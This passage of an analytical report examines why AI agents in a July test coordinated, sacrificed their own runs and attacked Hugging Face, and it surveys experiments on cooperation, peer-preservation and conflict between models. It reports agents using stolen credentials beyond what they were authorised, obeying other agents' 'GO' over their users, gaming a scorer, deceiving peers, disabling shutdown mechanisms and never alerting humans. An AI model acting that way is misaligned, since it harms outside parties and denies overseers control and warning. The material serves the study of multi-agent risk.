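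Supporters of this idea compare the agents to ants. An ant follows a chemical trail other ants have left, without needing to know that this helps the queen reproduce. Following trails usually benefits the colony, but it also makes ants easy to exploit. Some beetles live as parasites in ant colonies, and some species of ant get other ants to work for them. An agent that follows any instruction it finds could likewise end up working for whoever wrote the instruction.

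This version depends on OpenAI having rewarded helpers for the lead agent's result, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Some published training methods do this and others don't. Such a reward is still partly a group reward, because it depends on another agent's success, although supporters of this version say it requires none. But an agent trained this way learns to obey, rather than to give up its own score when the others gain enough, as in the previous section's account of group reward. It would run a useless experiment as readily as a useful one if ordered to.

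Several agents treated the group as an authority. KAM1196A wrote that it should "obey collective", and the agent that accepted "permadeath" gave "Team asks test" as a reason. In the investigators' paraphrase, an agent that had obtained some login credentials noted that the board did not prohibit using them outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. Another found a private key exposed in some logs and asked the other agents, not a human, for urgent containment.

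If the agents had simply followed orders, recruiters probably wouldn't have needed to argue with them. EARLY[big] asked whether the sacrifice was worth it, and KAM1196A tried to delay. The first volunteers weren't acting on an order, since 49903 had only suggested an idea. Agents also disobeyed each other. One noted that many agents were violating a HOLD, but decided to obey it. Another saw that an agent had apparently uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided not to get involved.

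Some agents also cared who was giving instructions. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something it shouldn't have. Agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, so that others could check whether two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents set up signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One planned to use its signature only for high-stakes decisions. These agents weren't following every instruction they found, though at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

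An agent that crashed itself because another agent told it to would have been following instructions, though from the wrong source. If the agents mostly followed orders like this, some commentary on the incident has the wrong emphasis. For example, Gizmodo quotes a remark that AI is becoming more like "a second intelligent species" than a tool that just follows instructions.

### Did the agents learn it from human writing?

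Before a model learns to follow instructions or earn rewards, it learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a story, it writes a continuation that resembles what people have written. The July agents' situation resembled many stories. They had found companions in an apparently hopeless test, a leader was handing out missions, and some members of the group believed they were already lost. In stories like this, a doomed character often volunteers to save the rest.

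*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) describes a more general form of this idea. Models enter a group with "implicit social priors", expectations about social life picked up in training, and then adapt to the text in front of them (in-context learning). An agent that joined the message board after the first volunteers would see their reports. It might continue the pattern those agents had started, as well as the one it learned from human writing.

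The agents wrote to each other like people working on a project. PHASEONE[big] promised "WILL_CREDIT_AND_COLLAB" when it asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. Credit helps human researchers build a reputation, but nothing suggests that it was useful to PHASEONE10841. Agents also congratulated each other on discoveries and wished each other luck. One agent that returned after a long silence thanked the agent that had taken over its work.

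These habits show that the agents learned their manners from human writing, but they are weak evidence about why some of them gave up their runs. A model that had learned self-sacrifice from group reward would still describe it in human language.

Comparing the agents' choices with people's is more informative. *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, by Van Lange and Bergmann, reviews decades of research on cooperation. People are generally more willing to help when it takes a small sacrifice than a large one. In one kind of experiment, a person chooses between, say, two green apples and one red one. If people believe that someone else will choose after them, around 70% or more take a green apple, so that the next person still has a choice. Cooperation between groups is fragile because people tend to mistrust outsiders and favor their own group.

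The July agents fit this description fairly well. They shared information constantly and risked their own tasks less often, although Wijk and colleagues say many agents did. They were also much more considerate towards each other than towards outsiders. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, and none did so.

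But under almost any explanation, we would expect small acts of help to be more common than large sacrifices. Novelists and journalists often write about people who gave their lives for others, partly because this is rare. A model that copied stories might therefore sacrifice itself often, while one that copied ordinary human behavior should seldom do so. Human writing is also full of deserters, cheats and people who report wrongdoing, so we could have traced the agents' behavior to it just as easily if they had abandoned each other or alerted OpenAI.

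Human writing also doesn't explain why some models cooperate better than others, since they all learn from much of the same material. Anthropic had several teams of its agents each build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. It expected such projects to be a harder test because coordination gets much more difficult when agents depend on each other's work. If reading about human solidarity were enough to make agents cooperate well, we might expect them to find this easier.

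Human writing is more convincing as part of an explanation. Stories could inspire the first few sacrifices, and later training could then make such sacrifices more or less common.

### Did the agents cooperate because they were copies?

A popular explanation for the agents' cooperation is that an agent can expect its copy to make the same choice it does, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

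The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can either stay quiet or inform on the other. Levinson (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*, uses these payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | B stays quiet | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
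| **A informs** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets more by informing, whatever B does. If B stays quiet, A gets 5 by informing instead of 3, and if B informs, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so two selfish suspects will both inform and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by staying quiet.

Now suppose that B is a copy of A with the same information, and let c be the probability that they make the same choice. If A stays quiet, it can expect 3 × c. If it informs, it can expect 1 × c + 5 × (1 − c), which is 5 − 4c. Staying quiet is better when

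3c > 5 − 4c,

or when c is greater than 5/7, about 71%. An agent that is 90% sure its copy will choose as it does can expect 2.7 from staying quiet and only 1.4 from informing.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good argument. A and B are in separate cells, so A's choice doesn't cause B's. Under causal decision theory, A should consider only the effects of its choice, so it should inform even on its own copy. Under evidential decision theory, A should also treat its choice as evidence about B's, so it should stay quiet if the two are similar enough.

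Even if we accept the argument, it does not justify a one-sided sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies face the same choice and both do better if they cooperate. An agent that ends its run for a recruiter gets nothing back. For example, suppose it loses 1 and the recruiter gains 3:

| The volunteer's choice | Volunteer | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Ends its run | −1 | +3 |
| Carries on | 0 | 0 |

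Even if the volunteer is certain that the recruiter would do the same in its place, it still loses 1, because the recruiter isn't in that position.

The copies could have made an agreement beforehand. If each had an equal chance of becoming the volunteer, a rule that the volunteer must end its run would be worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 to each. A selfish agent would welcome this rule before the choice, but would want to break it if chosen. To go ahead, it would have to value keeping the agreement or care about its copies' scores. Being similar to the other agents does not give it either motive.

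KAM1196A came closest to this reasoning when it mentioned "continuity and fairness" and decided to honor its promise. But the promise was about a single experiment, and there is no sign that KAM1196A saw it as part of an agreement among copies. By "continuity" it may have meant sticking to what it had said earlier.

None of the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote says it made a sacrifice because it was a copy. Agents did call each other "exact duplicates", but they meant that they had the same task. PHASEONE10841 used the phrase about PHASEONE[big] when it decided to hand over its notes, and added that the newcomer had a large budget and "can take over research". This makes sense if PHASEONE10841 wanted the task solved and didn't mind who solved it. But it gave up very little by sharing its notes, and it was still running later that day.

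Several agents also distinguished themselves from the rest. PHASEONE[big] chose its name to avoid being confused with PHASEONE10841. EARLY[big] contrasted the benefit "for team" with "our chance", using "our" to mean its own. Another agent worried that a message could come from "another agent maliciously/spoofing". If it had expected every other agent to choose as it did, it would have had less reason to suspect malice.

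These passages are also evidence against a related explanation, that the agents didn't firmly distinguish themselves from others. Training changes the underlying model, not the individual agent, so the model may never learn to keep one agent's interests separate from another's. An agent might then adopt a goal from another agent's message as its own. This could have happened in some cases, but EARLY[big] plainly understood that it was giving up its own chance.

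Being copies may have helped the agents cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood extremely short messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Recruiters may have had the same advantage, since an argument that convinced a recruiter would probably convince a copy of it too, even if neither thought about being copies.

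### How could researchers tell the explanations apart?

A mixture of explanations fits the July cases better than any single one. EARLY[big]'s change of mind points to pressure or obedience, while the early agents that volunteered without being pressed fit group reward or human writing better. But too many things varied at once to separate these explanations. ARVO36861B's message, for example, urged KAM1196A on, reminded it of its promise and told it that hundreds would benefit, so we can't tell which part worked.

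An experiment could change these one at a time. Researchers could send an agent the same request once or ten times, or keep the wording the same and change only the number of agents that would benefit. They could tell it that its peers are copies of itself or different models, making sure that both send identical messages. They could also compare versions of a model from different stages of training. If each explanation were the only one at work, they should find roughly the following:

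| Explanation | More pressure | A larger benefit to the group | Peers are copies | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Each request makes the agent more likely to agree | Little effect if the pressure stays the same | Little effect | More sacrifice after training that rewards agreeing with people |
| Instruction-following | One clear order is enough, and repeating it adds little | Little effect if the order stays the same | Little effect | More sacrifice after training as a helper that takes orders |
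| Human writing | An appeal to comradeship works better than a bare order | Some effect, if the stakes make a better story | Belonging to the same group matters more than being the same model | Sacrifice appears even before reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning about copies | Little effect | More cooperation when both sides can gain, but not more one-sided sacrifice | Much more cooperation with copies than with other models | Little effect once the model can reason about its copies |
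| Group reward | Little effect | More sacrifice once the benefit is large enough compared with the cost | Little effect, unless its teammates in training were always copies | More sacrifice when the team's score counted for more in training |

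## Do other models help each other at their own expense in experiments?

Outside researchers can't rerun the July test with HPIM, but they have run many experiments on how other models treat each other. In most of them, the helper gives up little or nothing. In a few, an agent must choose between its own work and another agent's, and the choice depends heavily on the model and on which agent needs the help.

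### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents share information when they lose nothing by sharing it. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play a game for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with a few of the 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask other agents for pieces, send them pieces and submit finished tasks. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. A finished task earns $10,000 in game money for the agent that submits it, but the researchers tell every agent to maximize the whole group's revenue.

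The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send everything others ask for, and submit tasks as soon as they are complete. A simple program that followed this policy finished about 204 tasks. The eight models did worse, some of them much worse:

| Model | Tasks finished, as a share of 204 | Requests answered truthfully | Change when told the best policy | Change with a bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
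| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 108% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46% | 52% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 66% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | +64% | +20% |

(A rate above 100% means that the model also sent pieces nobody had asked for.)

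OpenAI's o3 did worse than the smaller o3-mini, partly because it treated information as something to trade. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". About 39% of o3's private thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared raised o3's total from 34 tasks to about 100.

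Yadav and colleagues had a program handle one side of the exchange to test whether the models were unwilling to help or unable to. When the program answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all finished more than 90% of the maximum, so they could play the game. When the program made the requests and the models only had to answer, all three finished less than 20%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding help.

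The evidence for this conclusion is strong for o3 but weaker for o3-mini. When the program made requests on its behalf, o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%, although better requests should not have lowered it. o3-mini had also answered 95% of requests when the agents made their own. It may have struggled with the large number of automatic requests or reacted to them differently.

All eight models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that being copies of one model isn't enough to make agents cooperate, even when they are instructed to. The July agents did almost the reverse, sharing what they knew even though OpenAI had given each of them a separate task.

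Newer models can work well together on a shared task. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately, each on its own part of the code, found 21.

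That comparison overstates the group's advantage. The group used about four times as many tokens (27 million against 6.5 million), and about half of the flaws it found were outside the areas where the separate agents had to look. Within those areas, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the group did find flaws that the separate agents missed. Its agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw.

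Reviewing another agent's work took a little time, but it was part of the job. All 45 agents had the same goal, so none had to choose between its own task and the group's.

In the fantasy game project, where agents had to build on each other's code, some models avoided conflict by hardly working together. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. Those running the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but left most of their changes unfinished. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

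### Protecting a peer from shutdown

In the spring of 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or moving files between servers. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The model learned about its past dealings with this peer, but nobody asked it to protect it.

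All eight models sometimes protected the peer, at rates of up to 99%. They protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected some they recognized as uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that most of the models acted covertly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job and called it "unethical".

The experiment's set-up could have produced the result. Kahn describes earlier research by Google DeepMind on models that tried to prevent their own shutdown. Most of this behavior came from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and it almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

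Her answer addresses the wording of the prompts but not the rest of the scenario. A model that is told about a trusted partner, and then told that its own report will get that partner shut down, may respond by acting out a familiar kind of story. Potter and colleagues list four possible explanations: role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve the peer. Song says her team doesn't know which is right.

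A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, retested five of the models. Each model saw a trust score for its peer, from 2.1 out of 10 for a bad partner to 9.5 for a good one. In most scenarios, a better score led to more protection, as in the original study. The rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of their original results, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different figures for Gemini 3 Flash when it reran the model. The highest rate Kahn reports, 99.7%, comes from Gemini 3 Flash, so that number deserves little weight.

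The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models tested this way, protection of humans and AI peers did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to other AIs in particular. They may have been reluctant to let any good colleague, human or AI, suffer for a bad report.

The model usually gave up nothing by protecting a peer, since it had no score of its own to lose. In one version of one scenario, though, the researchers told the model that it was being watched and that they would retrain or replace it if it disobeyed. In another version, they told it that nobody was watching. They were looking for models that protected the peer only when unobserved, but a model that does this is avoiding the penalty rather than accepting it to help the peer.

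Having a peer also made the models protect themselves more. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when a peer was present and 1% when alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down. In July, by contrast, contact with peers led some agents to end their own runs.

### Helping when it costs the helper something

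*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) includes several tests in which an agent can help only by giving something up. It defines "welfare regard" as a disposition to consider for its own sake whether an action might benefit or harm another. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings. Claude behaved as if it had such regard 38% of the time. The other models did so 27 to 32% of the time, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate.

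These averages don't measure self-sacrifice well because they combine very different kinds of behavior. In one setting, an agent can comfort another that has received abusive comments on its code, which takes only a sentence or two.

A setting with a shared server is closer to the July cases. One agent has just enough server capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can't run anything unless the first pauses or cancels some of its jobs. Grok gave up its place in the queue most often, followed by GPT-5.5, with Claude, Kimi and Gemini doing so less often. The highest and lowest rates differed by 17 percentage points. Grok almost never comforted anyone, so how kindly a model talks is a poor predictor of whether it will give up its own work.

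When an agent using the server refused to make room, the waiting agent occasionally tried to trick it into canceling its jobs. In one case, a Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a false announcement that the simulation was over. The targeted agents generally were not fooled. Wijk and colleagues noticed no comparable attempts in July by an agent to steer the group's work for its own benefit.

In another test, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a stuck peer. The researchers wrote the peer's messages at five levels of distress. Claude kept to its own task when the peer showed no distress or only a moderate amount, but almost always helped when the distress was high or extreme. In one of the stronger messages, the peer said it felt it was "failing at something I should be able to do".

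Claude was nominally giving up its whole task, but the test consisted of a single reply, so it had no hours of earlier work to lose. Cassel and colleagues also ran this version only on Claude. The July recruiters made a different kind of appeal, telling agents that a sacrifice would help the group or that the agents had already failed, rather than pleading for help on the grounds that they themselves were suffering.

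Cassel and colleagues also had Claude monitor conversations between agents. Claude could step in when one agent was abusing another, but this would leave other conversations unchecked, and the researchers varied how many. Claude always stepped in when fewer than three would go unchecked, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. These results cover only three of the six conversations in the test, because the number made no difference in the other three.

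The loss in this test fell on other conversations, not on Claude. The test shows that Claude weighed one benefit to others against another, but it doesn't show how much of its own success Claude would give up. Agent 49903 did not weigh benefits this way in the words that Wijk and colleagues quote.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), helping another agent used up the helper's own turns. The agents had separate tasks and no shared reward, but sometimes one needed a change that only another could make. Without being told to help, the other agent made the change in 86% of trials when it had plenty of turns for its own work, 43% when it had fewer, and none when it had fewer still. When the researchers told agents to help, the rate was 87%.

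The helper gained nothing from a favor but probably lost little, since it could continue its own task afterwards. This is closer to the everyday help that the July agents gave each other than to their sacrifices. On tasks with a built-in trap, about 44% of the favors harmed an absent team, although there was always a safe way to help. Choudhury and colleagues did not normally tell the agents about this harm, whereas the July agents knew that they had gone beyond their task when they attacked Hugging Face.

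### Does it matter who needs the help?

Claude and Gemini favored their own model families in Cassel and colleagues' tests. Averaged across settings, the gap between how a model treated its own family and other families reached 13 percentage points. Grok treated other Grok agents worse than it treated agents from other families. Cassel and colleagues do not single out GPT-5.5, the only OpenAI model in the study, for favoring its own family.

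The researchers then gave some agents false labels. In a setting where Claude could pass resources to a coworker, it did so 51% of the time when the coworker was GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when the coworker was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The label had a clear effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the coworker's actual model.

Claude usually gave reasons other than the coworker's label for its choices. In 76% of sessions with a coworker labeled as Claude, it said it shared because that was efficient. In 87% of sessions where the label named another model, it said it kept the resources to focus on its own task.

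This makes the July agents' silence about being copies weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent may favor its own kind without mentioning it. However, Claude had a label to react to, while HPIM agents would have had to assume, or infer from the messages, that the others were like themselves.

Cassel and colleagues describe two earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict. Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that models cooperate more with models they believe are very similar to themselves. But Xie and colleagues (2024) had models play games in which one player must trust another with money, and most models sent less to an AI than to a human. Both findings can be true if models trust humans most and trust similar models more than dissimilar ones. The shutdown replication measured protection rather than trust, and found no significant difference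 between humans and AI peers.

An agent's role may matter as much as its peer's identity. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 comforted an agent working under them 43% of the time, but supported a struggling equal only 14% of the time. A manager may feel responsible for an agent it has sent to do a job. In July, PHASEONE[big] and its recruiters also had agents working for them, but mainly used that position to ask them for sacrifices.

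### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents can't all succeed. It told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each one. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed on a solution or stood down. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or had not ended after four hours. In other trials, all but one of the agents refused to keep fighting.

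In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the program ran in each language. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set them and let the winner take over. They did so without any agent being in distress or trying to recruit them.

The tournament works like an agreement that selfish copies might make in advance. Each agent had a chance of winning, so accepting the contest could be better for all of them than an endless fight. The losers could have broken the agreement once they knew the result, but they kept it. KAM1196A also said it would honor a promise, but its promise gave it no chance of being the one that benefited.

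The agents weren't entirely selfless. The agent assigned the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. The losers also gave up less than it seems, because if they had refused to stand down, they would have gone back to a fight they might not win.

### Public-goods games and shared resources

Economists have studied similar choices for decades with the public-goods game. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players then split it equally, regardless of how much each contributed.

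Each token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The player who contributed it loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. If everyone keeps their tokens, each ends with 20.

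People usually start by contributing a fair amount and then contribute less in later rounds, as they see others holding back. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports results for twelve language models playing the same game. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven ended up contributing more than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less, as people usually do.

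In the first round, eight of those eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but by the last round none did. A simple program that imitates people who contribute only if others do went from contributing 48% of its tokens to 7%, so the game could produce the decline seen in people. Learning from human writing might explain the models' first-round contributions, but it doesn't easily explain why most of them became more generous over the rounds, while people become less generous.

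Models were much more selfish in other experiments. Yadav and colleagues cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025), which found that reasoning models free-ride more in public-goods games. Cassel and colleagues report that the models in *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) mostly chose the selfish option unless they had a mechanism to support cooperation, such as a contract.

Models can also behave very differently when resources are scarce. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), which Cassel and colleagues also describe, agents competed for limited food. Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 models in 50%.

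Anthropic's agents failed to cooperate for a different reason. When copies of Claude played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment. They chose alike, as the argument about copies assumes, but their choice lowered everyone's score.

Something similar happened when agents shared a system for running jobs. With no other way to coordinate, each agent kept asking the system to run its own jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. All the agents had found the same poor solution, so none of them needed to be especially greedy to cause this.

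Selfish players in these games reduced the other players' points, and generous players gave up some of their own. But tokens in a game matter to a model only because its instructions or training lead it to pursue them. A model may give tokens away more easily than it would abandon a task a user has given it.

### Giving up everything

*Avalon-M1* (2026) includes a test of complete self-sacrifice, which is directly relevant to the idea that shared rewards teach agents to sacrifice themselves. Its developers trained a model by reinforcement learning on collective rewards and tested it at different stages in several social situations. In one, a crew draws lots to decide who will sacrifice themselves for the rest, but nobody can force those chosen to do it.

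The first disasters appeared after 200 steps of training on the group's success, which suggests that this training did not simply make agents more willing to sacrifice themselves. In both runs that ended in disaster, the agents chosen by the lottery left the decision to the group, the group handed it back to them, and nobody acted. One agent wrote that it was "Happy to go if the group thinks I should".

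In other tests of the same model, cooperation similarly held up when something enforced it or when it brought a benefit within the same session, but declined when it depended on trust. In a game called the stag hunt, players can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. The trained agents increasingly chose the hare. They said that relying on the others was too risky, and they did not talk about self-interest more often.

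Two failed runs are too few to measure how much the training changed the agents' willingness to die for the crew, but they count against the simplest version of the group-reward hypothesis. Agents trained on collective rewards may learn to cooperate when they can rely on each other without learning to sacrifice themselves unconditionally.

The failed lotteries also suggest that recruiters may have added clear instructions in July. An agent that leaves the decision to the group will do nothing if the group has no clear answer. ARVO36861B named KAM1196A as the agent that should act, reminded it of its promise and told it to go ahead. The same willingness to defer could therefore lead an agent to fail the crew in *Avalon-M1* and to agree to sacrifice itself in July.

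### Attempts to reproduce the July behavior

Two groups of researchers have tried to recreate parts of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents received a task they could not finish because the key they needed had supposedly gone to another agent by mistake. One line in their settings listed a shared message board, which nobody had told them to use. That line was enough for agents to start coordinating on the board. The difference from the comparison condition would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0003).

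This experiment reproduces the beginning of the July incident, when PHASEONE10841 had an impossible task and asked other agents for ideas. It supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks and a channel for messages contributed to the incident. But asking for help is very different from sacrificing a run, since an agent that asks may be thinking only of its own task.

The other attempt, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), measured how often agents asked each other for help, with and without a line in their instructions saying they had been trained to collaborate well with other agents when this was useful. Agents given the line contacted each other much more often. The researchers describe this as possible "crude evidence" that training agents to collaborate could increase unwanted coordination.

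It is crude because telling an agent about its training isn't the same as training it. An agent could read the line as permission to contact others, or as a hint that the researchers wanted it to. Agents in this experiment also often considered that they might be in a test or an artificial task. The researchers doubt that this explains why nearly all of them tried to cheat, but it could affect how they treated one another.

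### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things as help. A kind message, a shared piece of information and a canceled job can all count as cooperation, but only the last takes much from the helper. The experiments also differ in what the helper could lose:

| Experiment | What the helper could lose | An important difference from July |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Nothing | The agents' instructions told them to help the group |
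| Potter and colleagues | Usually nothing | The peer faced shutdown, and the helper did not |
| Cassel and colleagues, shared server | Jobs it needed to finish before a deadline | Only one other agent benefited |
| Cassel and colleagues, distressed peer | Its whole task | The peer appealed through its distress |
| Choudhury and colleagues | The effort of making a change | The helper could go on working after the favor |
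| Anthropic, conflicting tasks | The task its user had set | Standing down also ended a fight |
| *Avalon-M1* | Its character's life | A lottery chose the volunteers, and no recruiter pressed them |

Across these studies, agents help more when helping does little harm to their own work, when their instructions encourage it, and when they have a reason to trust or sympathize with the peer. They help less when they can't rely on others to do their part. These patterns fit parts of several explanations for the July cases, including obedience and training with shared rewards, but don't show which is correct.

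The models also differ. In Yadav and colleagues' game, o3 bargained over information it could have shared without losing anything, although its instructions told it to help the group. A year or so later, another OpenAI model shared its discoveries with hundreds of unfamiliar agents, although its instructions gave it only its own task. OpenAI's newer training in collaboration might explain the change, but so might the situation, since the agents in July had mostly impossible tasks and o3 had tasks it could finish. Nobody outside OpenAI can test these explanations by running both models in both situations.

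The shared-server experiment most resembles the more ordinary July cases, because an agent with a deadline gives up some of its own work and gets nothing in return. But that agent can pause a job and resume it later, and it is still running afterward to see what happens. Agent 53927 crashed its environment without knowing whether it would come back, to answer a question for agents that would go on working without it.

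## What does this change for people who run many agents?

The July cases cast doubt on three assumptions that people who run many agents at once rely on, often without writing them down: that agents with separate tasks work separately, that an agent's own score keeps it on its task, and that agents stop cooperating when helping requires sacrifice.

### Assumptions that failed

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and it had erased the old message board a few days earlier. The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some were exchanging messages again.

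Testing one agent can miss what a large group would do. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a particular way out of its environment. A test of a single agent will probably show nothing, but if the developer runs 1,200 agents, there is about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) that at least one finds it. If the agents are separate, each has to find it independently, so only one or two are likely to use it, but if they can talk, all 1,200 can. In July, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and about 700 joined the attack.

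An agent's knowledge can also outlast its run. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a successor, and agents that found the message board after 13 July took up the first group's habit of signing messages.

In July, the scores meant to keep agents working on their own tasks helped draw them away. The agents were trying to pass, and most had no honest way to do it, so they began studying the scorer and then did whatever the group needed for that research. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and credentials that the group could use. One agent noticed this and wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

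The threat of failing has little effect on an agent that thinks it has already failed. Poisoned agents hadn't failed, but believing they had made them easy to recruit. Operators who disqualify agents for a first offense, or let them believe they have been disqualified, may therefore create more agents that the threat of failing doesn't deter.

The sacrifices are weaker evidence about agents in general, because the published cases involve fewer than twenty agents and most of those thought they were giving up very little. But a group doesn't need most of its members to be willing. If one agent in a hundred would end its run when asked, a recruiter that can reach 1,200 agents can expect 12 volunteers, and many experiments need only one.

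The group also kept working after it lost its leaders. Activity fell sharply after all eleven main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped early on 12 July. But by the next day, an agent called CDA23 was coordinating others, and the remaining agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

Poor coordination slowed the group down more than selfishness did. For example, one agent's automated jobs kept blocking a queue that others needed, and the agent ignored their requests to pause.

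### When the group and the instructions conflicted

The agents that attacked Hugging Face generally seem to have known that nobody had asked them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check a small sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts for this. Agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and the investigators saw none conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

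Only a few agents are known to have held back. One refused to get involved after seeing malicious files on Hugging Face. OpenAI says some agents "walked away", and it quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Neither OpenAI nor METR says how many agents held back.

Another agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It decided that doing either would be too great an ethical risk and, as far as the investigators know, left the machines running. But it kept exploring Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials.

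The agent that vetoed the email to a dataset's owner may have been just as inconsistent. It has the same name, 38148C, as the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and first got the company's servers to release private data, though two agents could share a number. If it was the same agent, it objected to emailing one researcher but not to breaking into a company.

Other agents could also talk an agent out of its doubts. OpenAI describes one that was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it decided it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, although the second agent had no authority to approve anything.

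OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. The agents that intervened were trying to prevent harm, but an operator is unlikely to want agents on either side of such a dispute to damage systems on their own judgment.

None of the agents is known to have told a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. According to the AI analysis, some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." The investigators found no sign that agents like this one had looked for a way to report. Some posted what they saw on the message board instead. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own, and OpenAI began to investigate after one of its security tools raised an alert on 19 July.

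A single report could have ended the incident much earlier. Even 1,200 agents may not produce one, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same excuses for not reporting. A second model did not help in this case, since the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did not report anything either. Giving agents an obvious way to contact a person might help more, at least for those that can't see how to.

### How serious is it?

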